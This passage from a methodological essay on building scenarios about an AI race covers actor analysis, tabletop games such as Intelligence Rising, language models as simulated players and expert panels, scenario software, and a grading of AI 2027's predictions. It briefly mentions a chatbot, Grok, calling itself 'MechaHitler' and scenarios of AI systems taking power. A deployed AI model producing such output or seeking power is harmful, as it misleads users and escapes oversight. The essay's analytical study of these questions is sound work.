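| Laboratory | 3 | 1 | | 1 | 5 |
| Movement | 3 | 0 | 1 | | 4 |

A rough measure of the balance of power multiplies each actor's position on the agreement by its total influence. State A contributes −6, State B +6, the laboratory −15 and the movement +16, which adds up to +1. The supporters are barely ahead, and if State A cared about the issue at −2 instead of −1, the total would be −5. (The MACTOR software does a more elaborate calculation, which also counts influence that passes through a third actor.)

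However, the treaty needs the signatures of both State A and State B, so it is more useful to ask what pressure each state faces. The movement's pressure on State A is 3 × 4 = +12, the laboratory's is 3 × −3 = −9, and State B's is 2 × 2 = +4, a total of +7 in favour of signing. If the movement loses momentum after an election and its influence on State A falls from 3 to 1, the total becomes −1. State B faces no outside pressure to sign, so its signature depends on its wish to slow a race it is losing. If State B catches up, the treaty may lose a signatory even if public opposition is as strong as before.

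The table also shows a gap in the factor map. The laboratory is the agreement's strongest opponent, but the map has no arrow from automated research to the agreement. The analyst could add one on the grounds that firms that profit from automation lobby against limits on it. When all five factors are present, an arrow with a strength of −1 would lower the agreement's score from +1 to 0, a tie. A strength of −2 would lower it to −1, so the race without a treaty would become a consistent combination and the race with a treaty would no longer be one.

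### What MACTOR demands of its users

These numbers are no more reliable than the scores on the factor map, and they are harder to collect. Rees and MacDonell used the method to study New Zealand's health workforce, where professions compete with one another. They invited 51 representatives of the sector and interviewed 34, whom they sorted into seven groups of actors. One person they approached declined because of confidentiality. They also had to bring in an expert to fill gaps in the data for one group.

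They then reduced each group to a single whole number per cell, even though the representative bodies had 11 interviews and the consumers had three. This brings back the problem of averaging and hides what happens inside each group.

Rees and MacDonell found only ten peer-reviewed studies that used MACTOR. Their subjects ranged from aviation to aquaculture, and none was about AI. Rees and MacDonell warn that the software produces results so easily that users can be overwhelmed by charts. It accepts up to 20 actors, which would require 380 judgements of influence. For a scenario, a handful of actors and two readable tables are probably enough.

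### The hero's journey

An actor table contains characters with aims and enemies, but no guidance on how to shape a story. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012) addressed this in *Scenarios: A Hero's Journey across Turbulent Systems* (Journal of Futures Studies). They object that two-axis scenarios do little to make people question their existing world views and are often written by outsiders, and they wanted the participants to create the stories themselves.

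Participants first place present and emerging changes on a timeline. They then work outwards from a change to its consequences and the consequences of those, a technique called a futures wheel. Next they draw influence maps and look for loops that speed change up or hold it back. Only then do they turn to the story:

- The influence map becomes the scenery.
- Archetypes, the recurring figures that the psychologist Carl Jung saw in myths, such as the hero and the trickster, suggest a cast.
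- The hero's journey, a pattern in which someone leaves familiar surroundings, faces trials and comes back changed, supplies the plot.

In the five-factor example, the hero could be a safety engineer whose reviews the laboratory cancelled. She copies the emails, loses her job, finds a mentor in a retired arms inspector, testifies at the inquiry, and helps write the inspection rules in the treaty. Most readers would remember this story better than a chain of four arrows, and it shows that somebody took a risk to turn an accident into a scandal.

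The hero's journey also distorts the map. It ends with a return, so the story would probably stop when the leaders sign, before the agreement can lose public support. It credits one person's courage with an outcome that needed an election and a rival government's consent. The pattern is even less suitable for a map whose factors form a loop, because a loop has no ending to match the hero's return.

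Schultz, Crews and Lum, who designed the process, tested it inside a Fortune 500 company and report that the resulting scenarios became a significant part of the company's culture. This claim about their own process shows that employees liked the stories or found them useful, but not that the stories were well reasoned.

### Who tells the story, and from where

Raven and Elahi (2015), in *The New Narrative*, apply literary theory to scenarios. They distinguish the plot, a sequence of events, from the narrative, one narrator's account of those events. They compare the plot to a route map and the narrative to the journey. Every narrator leaves things out and takes a side. This is true even of a report that seems to have no narrator, because someone chose the scenes.

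Tense affects how readers respond. The past tense makes events look settled, and the present tense makes them feel undecided. Raven and Elahi think the future tense invites scepticism because people know it from manifestos, policy documents and advertisements. The narrator's position matters at least as much, as three ways of telling the blackout show:

| Narrator | What readers learn | What they miss |
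|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the laboratory, in the first person and past tense | How managers came to cancel the reviews | Why State B agrees to a treaty |
| A minister in State A, followed closely in the third person and present tense | What a government knows while the power is out | Whether the blackout is an attack |
| An all-knowing narrator in the third person | Everybody's plans and motives | The uncertainty that everybody in the story faces |

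An all-knowing narrator suits a reader who wants to understand how the causes fit together. The minister's limited view seems better for testing a plan, because a reader who already knows that the blackout was an accident can't fairly judge whether the minister should have put the armed forces on alert.

Raven and Elahi also sort stories about the future along two lines. In a "diegetic" story, a new technology dominates a lightly sketched world, while in a "mimetic" one, the world around the technology governs what it can do. A "spectacular" story relies on impressive sights, and a "dramatic" one on relationships. A story in which a superhuman system shuts down a continent overnight is diegetic and spectacular. The engineer's story, in which rivalry and office politics explain the accident, is mimetic and dramatic. Someone who starts from a factor map will usually want a mimetic story, because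 the map describes the world around the technology.

Raven and Elahi admit that good technique can't make up for weak research. They also think that every narrative may be meant to persuade, and that clients, rather than writers, usually choose a scenario's purpose. *Narrative Rhetorics in Scenario Work* (Zhan Li, 2014) likewise treats scenarios as rhetoric that pushes organisations to decide and act. Readers can reasonably ask who paid for a scenario and whose point of view it adopts.

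### Letting people play the parts

A writer who invents every character's decisions tends to make them all use her own common sense. In a tabletop exercise, other people make the decisions. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI, grew out of a role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017.

Four teams usually play, two as the American and Chinese governments and two as technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, using the teams' budgets, their soft, hard and cyber power, and dice. Research advances through four levels to "radically transformative AI", which would change society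 as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that gets there rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours. Several things kept happening:

- Companies sided with their own governments. Players on the two Chinese teams spent most turns planning together at one table, though nobody had told them to.
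- More than one team often reached the top level on the final turn. Each rolled separately for safety, and a single unsafe system spoiled the ending.
- Teams stole one another's research, and many players discovered only near the end that poor security had wasted their work.
- In quite a few games, the side that was losing attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. When one did, usually at least one party secretly broke it.
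- No team put off deploying its system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

The better endings generally came from early cooperation between states or from a pause before the top level.

The five-factor map leaves out two of these developments. It has no factor for the security of the laboratories' secrets, though theft can suddenly change who is ahead. It also has only two states for the agreement, absent or in force, but in the games players often broke an agreement that was in force. Adding a third state, "signed but secretly violated", would probably improve the map more than another round of scoring.

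The games also cast doubt on the chain from accident to treaty. AI became the deciding issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, and then only at the end, because progress was so fast. But the designers had made progress faster than they expected it to be, partly to shake players' assumptions, and voters would have more time to react in a slower race.

### How far to trust the games

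Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The same three people designed and ran the game, recalled what happened and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They mostly write "in most games" or "in quite a few games" without giving counts, so a reader can't tell a pattern in 25 games from one in 40.

The players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans already interested in AI. The five conference games were all held at gatherings of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common. The players' backgrounds weaken some findings and strengthen others. Westerners played the Chinese government as steady and careful about safety, which may show only how they imagine China. The facilitators also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to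 playing a Republican one. But if even players who worry about AI risk never delayed a launch, less worried executives seem unlikely to do so. However, a game has no real consequences, and players may have acted out their idea of a ruthless company.

The absence of delays in all 43 games can also mislead, because even if the games were independent, it would be consistent with a chance of delay of up to about 7 percent per game. A writer could therefore include a company that stops at the last moment, as long as she gave it an unusual reason.

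*AI 2027* lists war games among its sources but doesn't identify which plot developments came from them. A writer who uses games could fix this by logging each surprising move, who made it and whether it recurred in later games. Running many games, as RAND did, shows which moves recur, and this helps to distinguish a player's whim from a response that the situation tends to produce.

### Language models as players

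People are slow and expensive players. The 43 games took four years, while a computer could play the same opening a thousand times in a few days, changing one detail each time. Researchers have begun to test computer players in simulated wars and diplomatic crises. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) puts ordinary commercial language models in command of nations in possible future conflicts, gives them a choice of modern military actions, and checks their decisions for legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. It adapts a 2024 experiment that scored how far models playing nations escalated a crisis over time. It also describes WarAgent, a 2024 project in which model-driven agents replayed the two world wars.

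*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) continues this line of work by examining how models judge risk and frame arguments in geopolitical simulations. These experiments are about military and diplomatic conflict, so their design could be used to simulate an AI race, but they provide no findings about one.

A scenario writer could use such a simulation to look for moves she hasn't thought of, but how often an outcome occurs in it is a much less reliable guide to how likely that outcome is. A thousand runs of one model are more like one player playing a thousand times than like a thousand players, so if the model tends to escalate, most of the runs will end badly. Replaying a famous war has a further problem, because the model's training data almost certainly includes how the war ended. Running the same game with several models, and with people for a few rounds, would show which results depend on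 the player.

### Does the cast decide the ending?

One objection to all these methods is that choosing the actors already decides the outcome. The invented table supports this objection, because if the analyst leaves out the movement, the pressure on State A changes from +7 to −5 and the treaty fails. Intelligence Rising has no team for the public, which appears in the game mainly through elections and a score for global stability. Its players were therefore unlikely to produce a treaty that campaigners had forced on governments.

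The rules can decide the ending as well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, it had to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or in the courts, and the facilitators found nationalisation harder in the United States than in China. Both findings may be true of the real world, but the games don't provide independent evidence for them. The alliances between companies and governments are better evidence, because players formed them without being told to.

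The designers tested their choice of actors to some extent. In early versions they added other teams and found that actors without advanced AI research or direct authority over it had few available actions and rarely changed the result. This partly answers the objection, but the finding depends on what a team is allowed to do. A public movement that can swing an election or call a strike in a data centre has more options than one that can only issue statements.

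A writer can limit the problem by using the factor map to choose the actors. If no one in the cast can influence a factor, an actor is missing, and if an actor can't influence any factor, it probably doesn't belong in the story. She can then remove each actor in turn, as in the example, to see whether the ending reverses. Readers will know that the treaty in her story depends on the movement and can ask how likely such a movement is, though the choice of actors still won't be neutral.

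### Names that go out of date

Specific actors make a scenario vivid but also date it. The designers of Intelligence Rising chose Microsoft as a player because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. They later conceded that the game focused on giants like Alphabet and Microsoft, while small start-ups were leading much of the innovation. They also hadn't foreseen the role of individuals such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By contrast, they think the game's technology tree, designed in 2020, described progress up to 2024 surprisingly well.

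A scenario that runs from 2026 to 2035 includes the American presidential elections of 2028 and 2032, so a writer who names the president would have to guess who wins. The writer can instead refer to roles, such as "the state that is behind" or "the laboratory with the most computing power". *AI 2027* takes a middle approach by inventing a company, OpenBrain, to lead the race. Readers can picture a firm, and the story still works if a different real firm takes the lead.

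Describing actors by role loses information, though. Shell's planners studied the actual rulers of oil-producing states, and they would have learned far less by considering only "an oil-producing state". Real names therefore make sense for the next year or two, while the people in charge are known and their habits matter. Further ahead, the writer can switch to roles and describe two or three kinds of person who might fill each one, such as a president who trusts treaties and one who doesn't. If one would sign an agreement and the other would refuse it, the story should split there.

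## Software, data and language models

The five-factor map is small enough to work out by hand, but a map of 25 factors needs software. No single program covers every step from the list of factors to the story, so analysts move the map between two or three programs, each of which needs it in a different form. The scores they enter usually come from human opinion, but some researchers now ask a language model for the scores, the map or the finished story.

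### The programs

Gephi is an open-source program for drawing and analysing networks of any kind. ScenarioWizard, which ZIRIUS maintains, and the University of Bern's *Prophesy*, an Excel add-in for Windows, both do the calculations for cross-impact balances. The other programs in the table appeared in earlier examples.

| Program | What the analyst enters | What it computes | What she gets back |
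|---|---|---|---|
| Gephi | A list of factors and arrows | Network measures, filters and layouts | A picture of the map or of part of it |
| ScenarioWizard | The states of each factor and a score for each pair of states | Whether each combination is consistent | A list of consistent combinations |
| Prophesy | The same scores, in Excel | The same balances, with random variations of the scores | Scenarios and how far they withstand the variations |
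| MICMAC | A table of influence scores | The table multiplied by itself | Rankings and the four-part chart |
| MACTOR | Actors' positions and their influence on one another | Likely alliances, conflicts and the balance of power | Tables and charts |
| Analytica | A diagram with probabilities for the uncertain quantities | Many random simulations | The likelihood of each outcome |
| Insight Maker | Stocks, flows, rates and delays | The level of each stock, step by step | Curves over time |

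ScenarioWizard is free to download. Users can check its results by hand on a small map, because the consistency test uses only sums and comparisons. MICMAC and MACTOR are also free. According to Ross Dawson's *Software and Tools*, a futurist's directory, people have downloaded Godet's programs more than 35,000 times since he began giving them away, and a cloud version has existed since 2015.

Prophesy is less well known, but it lets users set custom update intervals. The order of updating determined how the five-factor example ended, so a setting like this may matter more than most of the scores.

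### From spreadsheet to ego network

The analyst starts with a spreadsheet that has one row for each arrow. For the five-factor example, it looks like this:

| Source | Target | Weight | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | V | 2 | + |
| R | I | 2 | + |
| V | R | 3 | + |
| V | T | 2 | − |
| T | R | 2 | − |
| T | I | 1 | − |
| I | O | 3 | + |
| O | T | 3 | + |

The sign has its own column because many network measures make no sense with negative weights. She saves the sheet as a CSV file, a plain-text table that most data software can read, and uses Gephi's spreadsheet import wizard to open it as a list of directed links. Gephi draws five nodes and eight arrows. She can colour the arrows by sign and save the network in GEXF format, which stores the nodes, the links and their properties together.

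Next she looks for the ego network filter, which a Packt handbook on Gephi lists in its index under "Topology". If she enters I, for the incident, and a depth of one, Gephi hides rivalry and its arrows, which reappear at a depth of two.

The filter is more useful on a crowded map. Needham (2012), in *gephi*, loaded a network of people at the software consultancy ThoughtWorks. Almost all of them had so many links to each other that he could hardly read the map, so he used the filter to show one person's links at a time.

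ScenarioWizard needs more data than the spreadsheet contains, because it works with pairs of states. Five factors form 20 directed pairs, and each pair needs four scores because each factor has two states, for a total of 80. The eight arrows account for 32 of these, and the rest are zero. A formula in the spreadsheet can produce all 32 by multiplying each arrow's strength by the signs of the arrow, the source's state and the target's state.

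This saves typing but assumes that the scores are symmetrical, which is doubtful. Entering the two rows of each block separately is safer, though it takes 16 judgements instead of eight. The analyst should also add a column for the source of each score, which in most maps would nearly always be a person.

### Scores from experts

Most scores come from small groups of experts. Ross and Ross describe the usual complaints about these groups: organisers pick the members, a majority or a dominant person can decide the outcome, few groups document dissent, and later readers often can't trace how the group reached a score.

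Experts also have to reduce each relationship to a number, which can hide how the effect changes as the cause grows stronger. Stankov, Useche and Meisel (2021) developed a questionnaire that collects scores visually by showing experts a standard set of cause-and-effect graphs, some of them curved. A curve would suit the arrow from public opposition to the agreement, because mild opposition may leave a government unmoved while strong opposition forces it to act. A single +3 can't record that difference. An analyst who sees such a curve can give opposition three states instead of two.

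### Scores from papers and strangers

In *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026) tried to construct scenarios without a workshop, using the adoption of renewable energy as a test case. They searched two databases of academic papers, kept 81 of 306 results and found 36 factors. Asking experts about every pair of factors would have required 1,260 judgements, so they took the strengths of the links from the papers.

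These papers report path coefficients calculated from surveys. A coefficient estimates how much one factor changes, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same. Thompson and colleagues used the coefficients to rank the factors by direct and indirect influence, and kept the seven that most influence the others or are most uncertain.

This is better evidence than a group's first impressions, but weaker than it looks. When papers disagreed about a link, Thompson and colleagues used the largest coefficient, which raises the scores. In the ten-factor extract they print, four links score 1, the top of the scale. They acknowledge that a missing link may only mean that the papers they selected didn't report on it.

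To get scores between the states of the seven factors, the researchers then posted a link to a questionnaire on the social network X. People qualified as experts if, for example, they had worked in the field for five years, had published on it or sat on a relevant committee. In two weeks 31 people qualified, and 14 of them finished. The researchers didn't record how many people failed to qualify. Volunteers responded from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Iran and Australia, probably a wider range than most workshops attract. The researchers used the median answer for each score.

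ScenarioWizard found two consistent combinations, one with all seven factors high and one with all seven low. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this may be predictable, and the reason is visible in their table, where no factor's high state holds back another's. The map therefore has no dampening loops, and each extreme supports itself.

They wanted at least three scenarios, so they relaxed the consistency test by two points and got one more, which they call the base case and consider more realistic. In it, awareness of renewable energy is high but people find it hard to use. This scenario may well be the most believable of the three, but their map is evidence against it, because by their own scores four of its seven factors are in the less favoured state.

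Thompson has since applied the approach to the adoption of AI in higher education, as a second case in the doctoral thesis *A methodology for consistent scenario construction through novel crowdsourcing* (2026). Adoption is a good subject for the method because researchers can survey thousands of lecturers about their attitudes. There have been too few superpower rivalries for researchers to test in the same way whether rivalry makes a treaty less likely.

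### What the data cover

The best data on AI cover technical trends. Researchers estimate how much computing power developers use to train their models, and they measure the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time. These data help a writer choose a starting point and later notice which scenario the world is following, though early differences between scenarios can be small. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 2.5 times a year in The Plateau and 3.5 times a year in Take-Off. The largest run in Take-Off would therefore be only 1.4 times as large as the one in The Plateau after one year, but nearly four times as large after four years.

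A trend in computing power still doesn't show what rival governments will do about it. In the five-factor map, the factors are much easier to observe than the arrows:

| Part of the map | Possible evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| R, automated research | Tests of AI systems and developers' reports on their own work | Where "low" ends and "high" begins |
| V, rivalry | Spending, export controls and official speeches | How much of it is for show |
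| T, agreement | The text and the signatures | Whether the states obey it |
| I, incident | Reports of damage, if firms disclose it | Which incidents are serious |
| O, opposition | Opinion polls | Whether people will vote accordingly |
| R→I | Accident rates with more and less human supervision | Whether the rates hold for more capable systems |
| I→O | Polls before and after accidents in other industries | Whether AI resembles those industries |
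| V→T and O→T | A few arms control treaties | The strength, and for V→T even the sign |
| R→V, V→R, T→R and T→I | Scattered historical parallels | Nearly everything |

The consistency test depends on the arrows, the part of the map with the least evidence. A planner should therefore distrust a report that lists dozens of data sources without showing which of them support the arrows. Chip statistics and poll results can make a map look empirical even when every arrow came from one afternoon's discussion.

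### A panel that one model plays

In their study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050, Ross and Ross had one language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulate five experts covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society, and the European and global context. They instructed the experts to criticise one another and not to agree too quickly, but the experts had to reach one answer on each item and explain it.

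The panel worked in five phases:

1. It agreed on the scope and the time horizon.
2. It chose 15 factors.
3. It gave each factor three states.
4. It scored how each state of one factor affects each state of another, and rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5.
5. It set the starting situation and any special rules.

Fifteen factors with three states each have 210 directed pairs, and each pair needs nine scores, so the panel had to produce 1,890 scores. Few human groups would complete that many. In the fifth phase, the panel also added a rule that fast permits help the electricity grid more when public acceptance is high. Scoring one pair at a time tends to miss such a condition because it involves three factors.

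In the next, probabilistic step, the computer varied each score more widely the less confident the experts were, as in Ross's study. The standard deviation started at 0.2 for the most certain scores, and all the standard deviations grew by half between 2025 and 2050. In each of 10,000 runs, the computer drew a new set of scores and moved the system forward in five-year periods, adding random shocks, to produce one path from 2025 to 2050. The share of paths in which Germany's emissions were in line with net zero rose over time.

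Ross and Ross give two reasons for sampling. The stronger one is that the later steps need paths through time, not only end states. The other is the size of the problem, but 15 factors with three states each have about 14 million combinations, only 3.5 times as many as the Cascade Institute tested one by one for its world model.

A second panel of ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmental groups, then compared four of the paths and picked one. A third panel of three experts turned the chosen path into figures for energy models, such as a carbon price. The second panel had instructions to prefer paths that reach net zero, so its choice of one is not a finding.

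The chosen path also includes a policy change that the model doesn't explain. German policy stays moderately strict until 2040 and tightens in 2045, and the carbon price rises with it. The panel had classed the strictness of policy as a factor that changes at random between periods, and in this run the change happened to come in 2045. Readers of the narrative would want to know why the government finally acted, so a writer would have to invent a reason.

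Ross and Ross claim that their method can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost. They also kept the whole discussion, more than 250,000 words, so that anyone can see how the panel arrived at a score. This is more than most workshops provide, although it would take about 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The recorded arguments may not be what determined the scores, since a model can argue well for either side of most questions.

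They report no comparison with a human panel, so their study doesn't show whether five real energy experts would have given similar scores. Their paper had not been peer-reviewed when they released it in April 2026. Agreement among the five simulated experts is weak evidence, because one model generated all five and any mistake in its training would affect them all. The same model produced the confidence ratings, so the 10,000 runs reflect the uncertainty in those ratings and can't correct an error that was rated with high confidence.

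Ross and Ross suggest that the panel could use a different model for each expert, and that human experts could review or override individual steps. Running the same workshop 20 times and counting how often each score changes sign would also take little compute. In the five-factor example, moving two scores by one point each removed the treaty from the race, so the analyst needs to know how steady the scores are before she relies on the result.

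### Maps that a model draws from text

A language model can also draw a map from an existing document, as Axelrod's coders did by hand. *The Agentic Leash* includes a 15-factor map of a newspaper article, which shows that the output can look quite finished, but a map can look finished without matching the document. The usual way to check is to compare the model's arrows with those that careful human readers find. Precision is the share of the model's arrows that are in the text, and recall is the share of the arrows in the text that the model found.

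Both measures can mislead a scenario writer. Suppose an analyst writes two pages that state the eight arrows of the five-factor map, and three models each draw a map from them:

| What the model gets wrong | Precision | Recall | Consistent combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses T→I and invents I→V (+2) | 88% | 88% | All present; all absent |
| Misses O→T | 100% | 88% | All except T; only T |
| Gives O→T a minus sign | 100% | 100% | All except T; only T |

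The last row counts an arrow as correct if it connects the right factors in the right direction, whatever its sign. The map with the lowest scores leads to the same two futures as the original. The other two score at least as high on both measures but reverse the treaty's outcome, because public opposition no longer leads governments to sign it. Anyone who tests a model this way should also compare the consistent combinations and feedback loops of the model's map with those of the original.

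Texts about the dangers of AI are especially hard to map because they mix causes with reasons for belief, such as the comparisons with human evolution in the MTAIR diagram. A language model could easily draw an arrow from human evolution to machines taking power, as if the first caused the second. Someone who wants a factor map should tell the model to leave such links out, and then check that it did.

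Models may also add links that are common knowledge but not in the text. Requiring the model to quote the sentence behind each arrow helps, because a person can check the quote in seconds. Some added links will be worth keeping, like the unstated one between propaganda and weak rules in Kokotajlo's 2021 story, but the analyst should mark them as her own or the model's.

### Drafting the story

Companies already use models to write scenarios. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes how the Finnish food company Fazer and Unum Limited, the British subsidiary of an American insurer, used the Oxford method of scenario planning. Each company first identified its "ghost scenario", the unspoken picture of the future behind its current strategy. Fazer's managers agreed on a list of 15 assumptions in theirs.

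Unum's team used models to find sources on 15 topics, then read the sources themselves to judge whether they were credible. At a one-day workshop in February 2025, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as AI creating skilled jobs or displacing workers on a large scale. Each group worked out a sequence of events that could lead to a particular outcome by 2040. The team merged and refined these sequences before using a model to turn them into narratives, which the team also made into three-minute videos.

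Fazer's staff wrote descriptions of 200 to 300 words and had a language model expand them. In one prompt they asked it to make a description "more captivating", and in another they asked for a second opinion, with reasons why the future described might not be plausible. The second prompt is safer because a captivating draft can hide a weak link. Fazer also had outside experts review the descriptions and the data behind them.

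Ramirez and three colleagues estimate that the models cut the time needed to produce the narratives and videos by 50 percent at Fazer and 40 percent at Unum. Two of the four are managers at the companies. The estimates don't include time spent on interviews and workshops.

### Who owns the result

Managers may ignore a scenario they had no part in making, so it matters whether they still feel that a scenario written by a machine is theirs. Persson, Amann and colleagues tested this in *Co-Creating the Future with AI* with managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, who were planning the future of recycling. Ten managers attended a one-day workshop in two groups. Each group received a table of seven themes, such as product design and energy supply, and chose one future for each theme. A facilitator put the choices into ChatGPT with the instruction "Write a future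 scenario for recycling given this information".

Six of the ten answered a survey in the following weeks. On a scale from 1 to 5, five gave a 4 to the statement that creating a scenario had made them feel ownership of it, and one gave a 3. They rated the value ChatGPT added at 4.3 on average and the clarity of the method at 3.5. One respondent remembered "almost nothing" about the scenarios.

Persson and colleagues conclude that the method gave participants a sense of ownership, but they call the study a possible pilot because it was so small. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the study can't show what the model contributed to it. The managers were listening to a presentation while the facilitator produced the drafts, which suggests that any ownership came from choosing the futures and discussing the results.

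### Invented links and the common view

The Swedish drafts also show that a model can make up causal links. The instructions for two of the four scenarios included the same statement, that producers and private firms manage most of the waste. In "The circular evolution", this leads producers to change their business models and make products that are easier to recycle. In "Tough match", it leads to poor coordination and inefficiency. The instructions did not specify the effects of private management, so the model added effects that fit the tone of each story.

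Another problem with "Tough match" is that the version Persson and colleagues print omits increased reuse and recycling, which the managers had chosen, and says that recycling has become harder. Perhaps the model dropped these choices because they conflicted with others. A cross-impact table would have shown the conflict, and people could have decided what to do about it.

The study used an early version of ChatGPT, and current models follow instructions much better. But invented causal links may be harder to notice in a better model's smoother prose. A team can look for them by listing every "because", "led to" and "as a result" in the draft and checking each against the map. If a link isn't on the map, someone should decide whether it is a mistake or a possible addition to the map.

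The other worry is that models repeat the common view. Persson and colleagues cite the criticism that a model can only recombine existing material, so its scenarios extend the past, and they doubt that this process would anticipate a shock like Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They also cite research suggesting that wide use of the same models could make people's thinking more alike. They reply that a scenario only has to broaden its readers' thinking, and a future that is familiar to a professional forecaster may still be new to a recycling manager.

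Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, reports some evidence against the worry that language models make people's answers more alike. In one study, people who used language models as assistants made forecasts that were 23 percent more accurate, and their forecasts remained as diverse as before. Other researchers found smaller benefits, and answering a set forecasting question is a different task from writing a scenario. Pérez-Ortiz concludes that such tools should support policymakers' judgement and not replace it.

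The common view is quite useful for finding what a map leaves out. The military strategist who left public opposition off his map would probably get it back if he asked a model what he had missed, because so many people have written about public reactions to technology. Models are good at finding such omissions because their training text ranges widely. They may be less able to come up with a surprising future, and a request for one may simply bring back the surprises that people write about most.

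The training text of current language models very likely includes *AI 2027* and the arguments about it, so a model asked how an AI race might unfold may produce a similar story. The similarity wouldn't be independent evidence for either story. To find out whether her own map draws on the same text, an analyst can ask a model for a map before showing it hers. Where both maps contain the same causal arrow, she should check whether she has any reason for it besides having read about it.

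## How scenarios have fared when tested

Anyone can check a scenario against later events if it contains dates and amounts. *AI 2027* contains many of both, and in February 2026 two of its authors compared its account of 2025 with what had happened. It's harder to find out whether a scenario helped people make better decisions or misled them, and most of the evidence comes from subjects other than AI.

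### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For instance, the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach a valuation of 500 billion dollars in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at that amount in October, about six months after publication, so valuations moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

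The two authors put overall progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. These are some of the comparisons:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | 18 billion dollars | About 20 billion dollars |
| Leading company's valuation | 500 billion dollars in June 2025 | 500 billion dollars in October 2025 |
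| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories instead, which gives 58 to 66 percent, because they care more about what AI systems can do than about the chips behind them. That seems right, because the simple mean can obscure slower progress outside computing. If the seven computing predictions were exactly on schedule, the other eight would average only 53 percent.

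For one measure, it is unclear which prediction to grade. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path in the authors' original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for what they told the public, and the 1.04 figure for what they believed.

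Kokotajlo and Lifland then used the grade to revise the story's dates. *AI 2027* goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, the same events fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. When they published the grades, Kokotajlo expected automated coding in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s, both later than mid-2028.

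Stretching the calendar like this assumes that the scenario gets the causes right and only the speed wrong. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on a reinforcing loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If that loop is weaker than in the scenario, the events that follow could come much later than the stretched calendar implies, or never.

The evidence was also poorest for this part of the scenario, in which AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In a randomised trial that METR ran with tools from early 2025, open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, whose median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo think even this implies much less than a doubling for research as a whole, because researchers also need computing power. They graded real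 progress here as behind the scenario's schedule. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) called that grade arguably too harsh, because the team had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025 and progress during the year only raised the actual speed-up to the scenario's starting value.

Predictions in words are harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge most of them to be on schedule, such as the arrival of "personal assistant" agents that few people use. They concede that some were easy, because companies were already training models to follow a written specification when the scenario came out. The scenario may have been wrong that chatbots in normal use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, since xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo leave this open, because a footnote in the scenario excluded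 behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and Grok's was partly provoked.

Readers can also disagree about what a sentence predicted. The scenario says that developers frequently update their models. The authors count this among their successes, but one reader had taken "frequently" to mean every day or every week, and so gave the prediction a B or B minus. The authors graded their own predictions, which is a reason for some caution, but they published a spreadsheet of the numerical ones, so sceptics can regrade those.

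### Compared with what?

A pace of 65 percent would be poor if other forecasters had done much better. Lifland and Kokotajlo compare it with a survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. Respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88 percent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. The forecast in *AI 2027* was also too high. Respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while *AI 2027* came within about 10 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

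The survey isn't an independent test, however. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the AI Futures Project helped write, the survey tracks something close to the *AI 2027* worldview, in which automated research sets off a surge in capabilities. A sceptic who expects AI to matter mainly through slow adoption by ordinary firms would have asked different questions.

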